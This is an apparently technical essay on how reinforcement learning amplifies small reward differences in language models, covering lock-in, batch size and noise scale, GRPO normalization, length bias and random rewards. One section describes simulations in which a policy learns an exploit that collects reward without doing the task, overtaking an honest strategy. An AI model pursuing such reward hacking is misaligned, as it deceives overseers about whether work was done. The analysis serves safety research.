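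This reasoning puts no limit on how long learning takes. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) had already used the 1/t limit to show that, at sufficiently small learning rates, every action is tried infinitely many times, but those tries can be very far apart. If the best action's probability is exactly 1/t, the policy samples it on average about seven times between episode 1,000 and episode 1 million, and about seven more times before episode 1 billion, but detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes thousands of tries.

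Lattimore's theorem applies to runs whose length is fixed in advance, and for k actions its first condition limits that length to about Δe^(k/C) episodes. The lock-in can therefore last for a number of episodes that grows exponentially with k and still end eventually. Lattimore points out that this is why his argument has to break down in the long run.

Jia and Ouyang's result seems harder to reconcile with his. They prove logarithmic regret for learning rates up to the order of Δ/k, which can be far above Δ². But their bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with k. For 20 actions, a smallest gap of 0.01 and a largest gap of 1, the constant exceeds 10³⁶, so a policy could choose the wrong action throughout any feasible run without violating the bound. They also note that convergence at every learning rate does not imply low expected regret, because rare runs with very long delays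 can dominate the average.

The simulations in *Small steps no more* show such delays even on an easy problem. The four actions had average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, less than the gap between the best two. The simulations included ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Runs still far from the best action after a million steps |
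|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 10 |

In the stuck runs, almost all the probability was on a worse action. Another run at a learning rate of 100 made little progress for a long time and then recovered, as expected from the theorem. The paper leaves open why higher rates produce longer plateaus. Part of the reason is that the algorithm used no baseline, so even a small reward can greatly change the probabilities in the first update. At a rate of 100, a single reward of 0.05 for the second-best action raises its probability from 25 to 98 percent. At a rate of 1,000, the same reward reduces the combined probability of the other three actions to less than 1 in 10²⁰.

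Among the runs that found the best action, those with higher learning rates finished more precisely, so the paper suggests raising the rate during training. Lattimore reached a similar idea because his proof requires the tiny learning rate only until the best action has a secure lead. But the trainer cannot tell when this has happened without already knowing which action is best.

### Two behaviors with the same reward

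When two behaviors earn exactly the same reward, the first term in the brackets above is zero, and only the amplifying term is left. The AI safety research group Geodesic simulated this case in 2026 with a softmax policy over three actions, two of which earned the same reward while the third earned less. In the noise-free version, whichever of the two higher-reward actions started out more common came to dominate.

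Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that in noise-free training, the probabilities of all the worse actions fall to zero. If one of two equally good actions starts out more common, the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps rising.

With three actions, we can calculate how far the two good behaviors diverge. Under the equations, the difference e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₂) and the sum of all three logits stay constant, which determines the whole path. Suppose the good behaviors start at 6 and 4 percent, and the other 90 percent of attempts fail. When failures have fallen to 10 percent, the good behaviors are at 73.5 and 16.5 percent, and when failures have fallen to 1 percent, they are at 91.5 and 7.5 percent. The ratio between them has grown from 3:2 to about 12:1, although both always earned the same reward.

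Geodesic then started both good actions at the same probability and replaced the exact gradient with sampled batches, and the runs ended with different policies. If a batch contains more examples of one good action by chance, training reinforces that action more, even if every example earns the same reward. That action is then more likely to appear in the next batch. Larger batches, combined with a lower learning rate and more steps, reduced the spread between runs. Lattimore's continuous-time model leaves out the randomness of action sampling, so it probably understates the noise in an ordinary run.

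The starting probabilities usually matter more than the luck. A language model starts reinforcement learning with strong habits from earlier training, and two equally useful habits would rarely begin at the same frequency. In the example with two math methods, the better one gains on the worse one at the start only if it is at least 98 percent as common. If the worse method begins at 3 percent and the better one at 2 percent, the average update favors the worse one for most of the clearing-out phase, and a larger batch makes that outcome more certain.

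### An honest strategy and an exploit

An action with a larger advantage can lose at first in the same way. In another of Geodesic's simulations, a model chooses among three actions. It can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, use an exploit that always collects the reward without doing the task, or take an action that earns nothing. The exploit has an advantage of 0.2 over honest attempts.

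When the two strategies started out equally common, training led to the exploit. When the exploit started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest strategy first. But once the honest strategy had replaced most of the failures, the exploit began to grow more common, and with enough training steps it became the dominant strategy.

If the exploit is the best action, the condition π₁/π₂ > 1 − Δ/R explains the order of events. At the start, almost everything fails and R is about 1, so the exploit gains on honest attempts only if it is at least 80 percent as common. Once the average reward reaches 0.6, R is 0.4 and the exploit needs to be only half as common. At an average reward of 0.8, honest attempts are no better than average, so the required ratio is zero and the exploit gains on them however rare it is.

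The honest phase lasts longer the rarer the exploit is when the policy stops failing. Under the earlier growth formula for two actions, with a learning rate of 1, a noise-free policy takes about 270 updates to go from 1 percent exploits to 50 percent, about 2,500 from 0.1 percent, and about 25,000 from 0.01 percent. A developer who stops after 1,000 updates would find an honest model in the last two cases, even though the reward favors the exploit in all three.

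Sampling makes the honest phase less reliable. With small batches and a high learning rate, outcomes varied widely from some starting points. Even where the noise-free policy was still honest at the end of the run, some sampled runs found the exploit early and learned it. A single success in a small batch of failures receives a large positive advantage estimate, so one early success can lead the policy to learn the exploit even if its starting probability is low.

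Geodesic warns that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. Each simulation had only one task and three actions, and Geodesic asks whether the results would hold with more actions, many tasks or another way of representing the policy.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested part of the idea in real language models. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters. Both answered the same multiple-choice science questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly on A and refused on B, while Bob did the reverse. The training set contained 1,500 transcripts, half from each character, and afterwards the model answered as each about half the time.

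They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labeled A, rewarding only correct answers, whichever name it used. Across five repetitions, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A and fell from 40 percent to zero on B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on B instead made the model answer as Bob and ruined its accuracy on A. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

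So reinforcement learning can make one existing pattern of behavior more common relative to another, much as the equations describe, along with whatever else belongs to that pattern. Geodesic had simulated a version of this with two motivations that produce the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere. Which motivation came to dominate depended on which was more common at the start, and training rewards looked the same whichever one dominated.

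However, the Alice and Bob experiment does not test a near-tie. On A, Alice was right more than half the time and Bob never was, a gap many times larger than the noise in a batch of reasonable size. One of the follow-up experiments Geodesic proposes would come closer. It involves teaching a model a trait that has no effect on its reward, varying the share of responses that show the trait, and measuring how that share changes during reinforcement learning.

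## Batch size in language-model training: what a 2026 sweep shows

In the two-action problem, a fixed number of episodes gave the same evidence whether they were split into large or small batches, as long as the policy barely changed. In a language model, thousands of behaviors share billions of parameters, and the policy changes throughout training. Experiments on large networks suggest that batch size and number of updates still trade off in much the same way, up to a limit.

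### The gradient noise scale

How large a batch is worth collecting? McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, gave what became the standard answer. Let g be the average gradient and V the variance of the gradient from one training example, summed over all parameters. Averaging over B examples reduces the variance to V/B. In the simplest case, the objective has the same curvature h in every direction, and a step of size ε along the sampled gradient improves it on average by

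ε|g|² − ½hε²(|g|² + V/B).

The first term is the gain from moving uphill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of ε, the average improvement is

(|g|²/2h) / (1 + (V/|g|²)/B).

The ratio V/|g|² is the gradient noise scale. Doubling the batch size B almost doubles the progress per update when B is far below the noise scale, but adds little when B is far above it. When B equals the noise scale, an update makes half the progress that a noise-free gradient would allow.

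For a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues derived a relation between the number of updates S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given performance:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

Here S_min is the fewest updates needed with very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples needed with very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at that batch size needs 2S_min updates and 2E_min examples.

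McCandlish and colleagues expected the critical batch size to be near the noise scale, and in their experiments the two agreed to within about a factor of ten. The values ranged from 20 images for a small image-compressing network to more than 10 million observations for agents playing the team version of the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because the average gradient shrinks as a model improves but the noise does not.

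The two-action problem also has a noise scale, the variance of a one-episode update divided by the square of the average update. It equals σ²/(Δ²p(1 − p)), which is 10,000 episodes for a model that rereads its work half the time and about 250,000 for one that rereads it 1 percent of the time. The squared SNR is the number of episodes divided by the noise scale.

A network's noise scale, however, is a single number for all its parameters. McCandlish and colleagues caution that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. A batch large enough to estimate the main direction of improvement clearly can therefore still give an estimate that is almost pure noise for a minor habit.

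### Gradients that barely agree

Policy-gradient training worked for years with batches far too small to estimate the gradient well. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how poor the estimates were as simulated bodies learned to walk using PPO and TRPO, an older related algorithm. Standard implementations at the time estimated each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs (each an action and the situation in which the agent took it), which came from far fewer independent episodes.

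At several points in training, the researchers froze the policy, estimated its gradient ten times from fresh data and compared the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They also compared each estimate with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the estimates agreed poorly with one another and with the reference, and sometimes their similarity to the reference was zero or negative. Agreement was worst on the hardest task, a humanoid body, and it declined as training went on, although the agents kept improving.

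Differences in similarity can matter even when similarity is low. In the same experiments, a critic raised the similarity between gradient estimates only slightly at 2,000 pairs, yet agents trained without a baseline ended up with little more than a tenth of the reward of agents trained with the critic.

Ilyas and colleagues regarded the success of such noisy training as poorly understood. A formula in Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, accounts for part of it. If the average of the sampled gradients points in the true direction, then

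expected cosine similarity ≈ 1/√(1 + noise scale/B).

On two simulated control tasks, they tested a version of this formula that also allows for biased gradients. They estimated the noise scale from batches of 65,536 episodes, then predicted the similarity at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 on one task and 0.015 on the other.

In the harder task, a running robot with episodes of 200 actions, the noise scale was about 4,000 episodes. By the formula, a batch of 64 episodes gives a cosine similarity of about 0.125, so the update is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. A series of such updates can still go in roughly the right direction. If the trainer makes 64 of them while the true gradient barely changes, their sum contains as much information as one batch of 4,096 episodes, and its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.71.

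### The Tencent experiment

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues on Tencent's Hunyuan team tested how far this exchange between large batches and many updates holds in language-model training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, on the 4,853 math problems that remained after they removed those the model always or never solved. They measured progress as average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

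Batches ranged from 64 to 4,096 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 to 32,768 responses. The trainer used each batch for a single update. GRPO gets no learning signal when all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so the training system discarded those groups and counted only the responses it kept toward the batch size.

The learning rate was one millionth for 128 prompts and rose with the square root of the batch size. This rule suits Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates, quadrupling the batch halves the typical size of the gradient, so Adam's division doubles the signal's contribution to each step. The rule also doubles the learning rate, which doubles that contribution again. Each update then makes four times the progress using four times the responses, so progress per response stays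 the same.

Li and colleagues recorded how much training each setting needed to reach an accuracy of about 77 percent.

| Prompts per update | Responses per update | Learning rate, in millionths | Updates to target | Responses to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 122,880 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 2.00 | 30 | 122,880 |
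| 1,024 | 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 4.00 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 196,608 |
| 256, rate not raised | 2,048 | 1.00 | 100 | 204,800 |

For batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 prompts, the runs followed roughly the same learning curve when plotted against the number of responses. Fifteen large updates achieved about as much as 200 small ones. The values in the last column match exactly partly because accuracy was tested only at intervals.

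At 2,048 prompts and above, the match no longer held, and the model needed 60 percent more responses. Li and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate, so they could not tell whether there was no noise left for the larger batches to remove or whether other settings also needed adjusting.

In the last row, the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts while the learning rate stayed the same. The model needed 67 percent more responses, though the true increase could be as low as 50 percent because of the gaps between tests. The square-root argument predicts about 41 percent. The larger batch needed more responses because it moved the policy too little for the number it used, not because it lost information about the gradient.

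*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also supports scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. With a batch of 8,192 responses, square-root scaling learned faster than an unchanged rate and avoided the instability of a rate raised in proportion to the batch.

### How noisy the updates were

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also measured how the gradient's length changes with batch size. The average squared length of a batch gradient is |g|² + V/B, so if noise dominates, the length should fall as 1/√B, which is a straight line with a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. They found a slope of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts, so the gradient was still largely noise even with more than 8,000 responses per update.

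The decline slowed for the largest batches. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced the length to 0.82 of its previous value, compared with the 0.71 expected from pure noise.

We can roughly estimate the noise scale, which the study does not report, from these figures. Fitting the formula for the squared length to the slope of −0.468 gives about 38,000 responses, and fitting it to the last doubling gives about 30,000. With these estimates, the cosine formula gives a similarity to the average gradient of only 0.12 or 0.13 for an update from 512 responses and 0.4 to 0.5 for an update from 8,192, yet the model learned equally well per response from both.

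The estimate is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The runs used different learning rates and so visited different policies, and a parallel experiment with PPO does not fit the formula well. In that experiment, Li and colleagues trained an internal Tencent model on 13,405 math, science and logic problems, with one response per prompt. Learning curves matched at batch sizes from 256 to 2,048 responses but not at 4,096. The slope of −0.471 would imply a noise scale of over 10,000 responses, but the last doubling of the batch size barely reduced the gradient norm, which would imply a noise scale of little more than 1,000.

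### What this means for small advantages

Within the range where the curves matched, averaging over a batch and accumulating over many noisy updates were about equally effective. The run with 64 prompts did not do worst, as it should have if noise in individual updates prevented learning. Accumulating over many updates should also help a model learn a habit with a small advantage. For rereading in half of all responses, the SNR of one update rises from 0.32 with a batch of 1,024 responses to 0.9 with a batch of 8,192, but the accumulated SNR after 122,880 responses is 3.5 with either batch size.

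This is an inference, because Li and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not the frequency of any single weak behavior. Accuracy mostly reflects the habits that matter most for solving problems. The researchers note that two runs' curves can match under their definition even if the runs take different paths and end with different policies. Two models could both reach 77 percent accuracy while one had picked up rereading and the other had dropped it. To test the inference directly, someone would have to give a model a habit with a known small reward advantage and track how often it appears at each batch size.

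By the same reasoning, the total number of responses limits how well a model learns a weak habit, provided the learning rate scales with the batch size. If the model initially rereads in 1 percent of responses, the SNR after 122,880 responses is 0.7, and the habit will have become rarer about one time in four.

Larger batches did not make the runs in this experiment safer from early lock-in either. In the two-action problem, the risk of lock-in depended on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. With Adam and mostly noisy gradients, the corresponding ratio is the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size, and the square-root rule holds it constant. The exception is the run with the unchanged learning rate, which had a lower ratio and so should have been somewhat less exposed to bad luck but slower to learn.

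Cheng and colleagues conclude from longer runs that responses sampled in parallel and updates made in sequence are not interchangeable. They fixed the number of problems per update at 32 and varied the number of responses to each. Accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off with few responses per problem, while with many it rose more slowly but kept rising for longer. With enough computing power, the larger batches therefore reached higher accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite another study, ScaleRL, in which larger batches also started more slowly but reached higher final performance.

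These results could mean that noise eventually stops a model from refining its weaker habits, but there are other explanations. On hard problems, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one success, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with no successes. Cheng and colleagues also found that more responses per problem reduced the interference between problems, in which learning one makes the model worse at another. The Tencent runs reached their target after at most about 205,000 responses, so they do not show what happens in much longer training.

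### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Li and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a batch of 1,024 responses: 128 prompts with eight responses each, and 64 prompts with 16 each. They repeated the comparison with batches twice as large. In both cases, the learning curves and the lengths of the gradients were about the same. They concluded that, for these group sizes, the total number of responses matters, not how they are divided among prompts.

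*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (May 2026) seems to contradict them. It splits the variance of the gradient into two parts. Let W be the variance among responses to the same prompt, and U the variance between the average gradients of different prompts. For a batch of B responses with G per prompt,

variance of the batch gradient = (W + G·U)/B.

Sampling more responses to the same prompt does not average out the effects specific to that prompt, because all the responses share them. Under this formula, one response per prompt is always best.

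The researchers checked this by training a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, with a fixed number of responses per update. They sampled either one response per prompt or eight responses per prompt from one-eighth as many prompts. The variance was higher with eight responses per prompt at all 20 updates, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several subjects than when all were math problems. They approximated the variance from running averages that Adam keeps.

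The baseline in that experiment was each prompt's success rate, taken from data collected in advance. GRPO's group average is a poorer baseline, especially when the group is small. When rewards are nearly unrelated to the gradient, as with small advantages, this multiplies W by G/(G − 1), once the uniform shrinkage of the update has been corrected for. The variance becomes

(W·G/(G − 1) + G·U)/B.

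A larger group now has a benefit as well as a drawback. Suppose rereading raises the success rate by one percentage point on average, but its effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of ten points. If the model rereads half the time, U is about 1 percent of W for this habit. The table shows the variance of the update under both formulas, in units of W/B.

| Responses per prompt | Baseline known in advance | Baseline from the group |
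|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | not possible |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 1.64 | 1.66 |

The May paper found that, with a baseline known in advance, sampling eight responses per prompt gives a noisier gradient than sampling one. Li and colleagues found that, with a group baseline, groups of eight and 16 give almost equally noisy gradients. These results do not conflict, because they concern different baselines and group sizes, and the same values of W and U can produce both.

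Measurements by Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. With batches of 4,096 episodes, gradients were most accurate with a group size at or near 16 for GRPO and at or near one for PPO, which does not need a group.

The finding that only the total matters may not hold for more varied training data. The Tencent problems were all mathematical, and the sampling system favored problems the model solved about half the time, which probably kept U small. If U were 10 percent of W, groups of 16 would have 37 percent more variance than groups of eight, and the best group size would be about four.

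Cheng and colleagues compared the accuracy eventually reached with different ways of dividing a batch between prompts and responses per prompt. For a fixed batch size, more prompts worked better when the computing budget was small, and more responses per prompt worked better when it was large. The number of prompts had only a minor effect within a moderate range. The division that gives the lowest variance in a single update may not give the best final model, because it also affects which problems the model ever solves.

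Using varied prompts has a further advantage when the benefit of a weak habit differs from prompt to prompt. Eight responses to one prompt mainly show whether rereading helps on that prompt, where the effect may be five points in either direction. Detecting the average advantage of 0.01 requires many prompts.

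## How GRPO treats tiny reward differences and random rewards

The variance formulas for prompts and groups left out one step of standard GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division means a reward difference of 0.01 can change the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. GRPO also has biases that can make a behavior more common even when it earns no extra reward.

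### Two groups of four

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, give the advantage estimate for response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s,

where rᵢ is the response's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the version that Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the denominator also contains a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero.

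Here is the formula applied to two groups of four responses.

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.9025 | 0.00433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

In the first group, one response solved the problem and three failed. In the second, a grader scored all four responses highly and gave one of them an extra hundredth of a point. The advantage estimates are the same, so the trainer reinforces the fourth response equally strongly in both cases. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the advantages. The tiny constant in the denominator matters only when the differences between rewards are about as small as the constant.

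### What the division does for a small advantage

Suppose half the responses in a large group show a behavior that adds exactly 0.01 to the reward, and everything else adds random variation with standard deviation σ. Before the division, the average advantage estimates with and without the behavior differ by 0.01. After it, they differ by

Δ/√(σ² + Δ²/4).

| σ from everything else | Difference before division | Difference after division | SNR of one response |
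|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2.00 | no noise |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last row is the rereading example, where half of the answers pass. The division doubles both the effect of rereading and the effect of the luck that decides whether an answer is right. The SNR therefore doesn't change, and training still takes about 40,000 episodes to get the direction right.

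The first row could describe a stylistic habit on easy questions, where every response is correct and the grader consistently adds 0.01 for the habit. GRPO's division makes this difference 200 times as large. In the two-action problem with a learning rate of 1, a behavior with an advantage of 0.01 took about 10,800 updates to grow from 1 to 50 percent. With GRPO's division, groups of eight and no other variation in reward, the same increase takes about 45.

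GRPO treats grader noise the same way. If a grader scores four equally good responses 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the fourth gets an advantage estimate of +1.73. Unless all the rewards in a group of G responses are identical, the squared advantage estimates add up to G, so a group whose rewards differ only because of grader noise changes the policy about as much as a group with real successes and failures.

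Suppose half the prompts in a batch have pass-or-fail rewards with σ = 0.5, and rewards on the other half vary only through grader noise, with σ = 0.01. Dividing by σ makes the second half, which would otherwise add almost nothing to the update, contribute as much noise as the first and no signal. Detecting a habit that affects reward only on the first half then takes twice as many episodes.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also improve the SNR. Suppose a habit adds 0.01 to the reward on every prompt, while everything else that affects the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.05 on the rest. The habit's value is much easier to detect on the prompts with less variation. The division gives those prompts more weight, which raises the SNR of the whole batch almost fourfold. GRPO's ability to pick up a small advantage therefore depends on whether the advantage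 appears on prompts where little else affects the reward.

### Groups with identical rewards

A group whose responses all earn the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal, because each reward equals the group average and every advantage estimate is zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) gives the probability of this for pass-or-fail rewards as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that each response succeeds and G is the number of responses in the group.

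| Success rate | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 90 percent | 43 percent | 19 percent |
| 98 percent | 85 percent | 72 percent |

During GRPO training on math problems, the share of responses in such groups rose from roughly 60 percent to over 80 percent for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. As a model improves, there are more training problems that it solves on every attempt.

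Xu and Ding also object that a group's average is a poor baseline, but the error in that baseline adds little noise. At a 50 percent success rate, the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.18 for a group of eight and 0.125 for a group of 16. Both are more than ten times the advantage of rereading, but the reward of a single response has a standard deviation of 0.5. By Xu and Ding's formula, the baseline error raises the variance of the advantage estimate by a fraction 1/G, where G is the group size, or about 13 percent for a group of eight and 6 percent for 16.

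Groups with identical rewards add more noise, according to their estimate. For a prompt with a 90 percent success rate and a group of eight, they put the variance of GRPO's gradient at nearly twice that of a method with a good baseline, mostly because all eight responses get the same reward in 43 percent of groups, which then give no signal. This looks too pessimistic for a behavior with a small reward advantage. The remaining groups contain all the within-group differences in reward, and their rewards vary more than those in an average group. Under GRPO's formula, a group of eight in the two-action problem keeps about 86 percent of the information that the same responses would give with a perfectly known baseline. The figure is almost the same at a 50 percent success rate.

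The larger problem is that a nearly solved prompt provides little information under any baseline. Suppose rereading raises the log-odds of success by 0.04 on every prompt. Rereading's advantage is then 0.01 on a prompt with a 50 percent success rate, but only 0.0008 on one with a 98 percent success rate. Although the easier prompt's rewards are also less noisy, each response to it provides only about 8 percent as much information about rereading as a response to the harder one.

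### RAGEN-2: reward variance as a measure of signal

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, used reward variance to judge which prompts are worth training on. They studied language models that act over several turns and found that the models' written reasoning could stay varied while depending less and less on the task. They call this template collapse and attribute it to a low signal-to-noise ratio.

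Their training objective contains two terms besides the reward: a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied choices. The researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from each term. The gradient from the rewards grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the other two terms stayed about the same. When all attempts at a prompt score alike, the update can therefore come mostly from those two terms, which don't depend on which attempt was better.

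Their theorem divides a reward into a part that depends on the response and random noise with standard deviation ν. If V is the total variance of the rewards for a prompt, then

SNR ≤ √G × √V/ν.

This bound is weaker than it looks. V includes the noise, so √V/ν is never below 1, and for a group of 16 the bound is never below 4. It cannot show that any update is mostly noise. The proof allows a stricter version, since only the response-dependent part of the reward contributes to the average gradient:

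SNR ≤ √G × √(V − ν²)/ν.

This version does fall to zero when all the variance is noise. But neither version reveals much about a weak habit, because both count every difference between responses as signal, including the arithmetic errors that hide the value of rereading.

Wang and colleagues then filtered prompts by reward variance. In each round, they ranked the prompts by the variance of their sampled rewards and trained only on the highest-ranked ones that together accounted for 90 percent of the total variance. Most of the experiments used the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B and 128 attempts per round, usually 16 at each of eight prompts. The table gives the peak success rate in percent on four tasks. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, FrozenLake involves crossing a slippery grid, and the other two are math tasks.

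| Task | PPO | PPO with filter | GRPO | GRPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| FrozenLake | 67.0 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Countdown | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

Each test used 512 prompts, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance. The improvement on Sokoban is much larger, though its size is uncertain. In two other Sokoban comparisons with the same model, filtering raised success from 15.6 to 23.6 percent and from 17 to 38 percent.

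A more direct experiment divided the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. The models trained on the two quarters with the highest variance reached 21.1 and 19.5 percent, while the other two reached 10.7 and 11.0 percent. The lowest-variance quarter did slightly better than the one above it, so the result looks more like a divide between prompts with substantial variance and prompts with almost none than the steady decline Wang and colleagues describe.

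Reward variance is a poor guide to which prompts are useful when the variance comes from luck. On FrozenLake, filtering by variance clearly helped when up to half of the outcomes of moves were random, but the benefit disappeared when 80 to 100 percent were. Filtering also hurt when all prompts had similar variance, because it discarded data without separating good prompts from bad ones. One GRPO run on FrozenLake lost 5 points this way.

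### Other remedies and what they gained

Xu and Ding's method samples one response per prompt instead of a group. Its baseline is a running estimate of the prompt's success rate, which gives less weight to old results as the policy changes. The method divides the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch of 2,048 responses. It also samples a prompt more often when its estimated success rate is close to 50 percent.

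Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards across the batch removes the amplification of tiny differences. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a response with a reward of 0.91 in a group averaging 0.9025 gets an advantage of 0.015 instead of 1.73. A stylistic bonus of 0.01 then has about as small an effect on the advantage as on the reward.

On five math competitions, models trained with this method and with GRPO had nearly the same average accuracy, 56.0 and 55.7 percent. When each model answered every problem 32 times and submitted its most common answer, the difference was larger, 63.8 versus 60.4 percent. Xu and Ding also report a 4.35-fold speed-up from not waiting for the slowest response in each group, but this comes from a simulation of tasks with very uneven durations.

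Kim and colleagues kept the groups but changed how they divided responses among prompts. In their larger experiments with three of the four models, they first sampled 16 responses to each of many prompts, discarded prompts with a success rate below 12.5 or above 75 percent, and sampled 48 more responses to each of the rest. The upper limit is stricter because, as the model improves, hard prompts usually become more informative and easy prompts less informative. They counted how many responses each method needed to reach the same accuracy, usually GRPO's best.

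| Model size | Responses per prompt | GRPO's responses relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 1.5 times |
| 4 billion | 64 | 1.5 times |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.5 times |
| 14 billion | 64 | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 1.0 times |
| 4 billion | 16 | 1.4 times |
| 8 billion | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 14 billion | 16 | 1.0 times |

The savings are smaller with 16 responses per prompt because the first stage uses half of them. Each update also took longer, by 21 percent for the largest model with 64 responses per prompt.

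All these gains are in accuracy, and none of the three studies tracked a weak habit. If such a habit helps solve problems, it should spread faster when training concentrates on prompts that the model solves about half the time. But a habit that earns a small bonus on easy prompts should spread more slowly, because the filter removes the prompts where the bonus stands out.

### A bias toward long wrong answers

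Every behavior discussed so far that became more common on average had a real advantage under the training reward. But GRPO can also favor a behavior with no advantage (Δ = 0). For example, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a bias in GRPO that may make incorrect responses progressively longer.

The bias arises because standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage estimate of −1 therefore receives a penalty of 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.0005 if it is 2,000 tokens long.

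Suppose a response has already gone wrong beyond repair, and the model either stops at 1,000 tokens or rambles on to 2,000. Both choices earn nothing, so rambling has no reward advantage. Let p be the probability of rambling. By the two-action formula, the average change in its logit is

α p(1 − p)(−0.0005 + 0.001) = 0.0005 α p(1 − p).

This is positive, so rambling becomes more common. Rereading has a true advantage of 0.02 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that advantage changes the logit of rereading by only 0.00002αp(1 − p) on average. The false advantage of rambling in a failed response is 25 times as large as the true advantage of rereading.

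Correct answers face the opposite pressure, because shorter ones receive more reinforcement per token. If the model rambled equally often in right and wrong answers, the two effects would cancel, since the advantages in a group sum to zero. So the bias lengthens wrong answers only to the extent that the policy behaves differently once an answer has gone wrong.

Models trained with GRPO often write longer responses as their accuracy improves, and they begin to check and revise their own work. Part of the growth in length may come from the algorithm's division by length rather than from longer reasoning earning more reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a corrected version of the algorithm called Dr. GRPO. Other factors also affect length, since Wang and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter during training in all eight environments where they measured it.

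### Training on coin flips

A random reward is the cleanest test of whether a behavior can grow without a reward advantage. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three kinds of misleading reward, following experiments that Shao and colleagues published the same year. A random reward is 1 with a fixed probability, here 50 percent, and 0 otherwise, whatever the model wrote. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third kind gives 1 to responses that match an incorrect answer, chosen because the model gave it most often.

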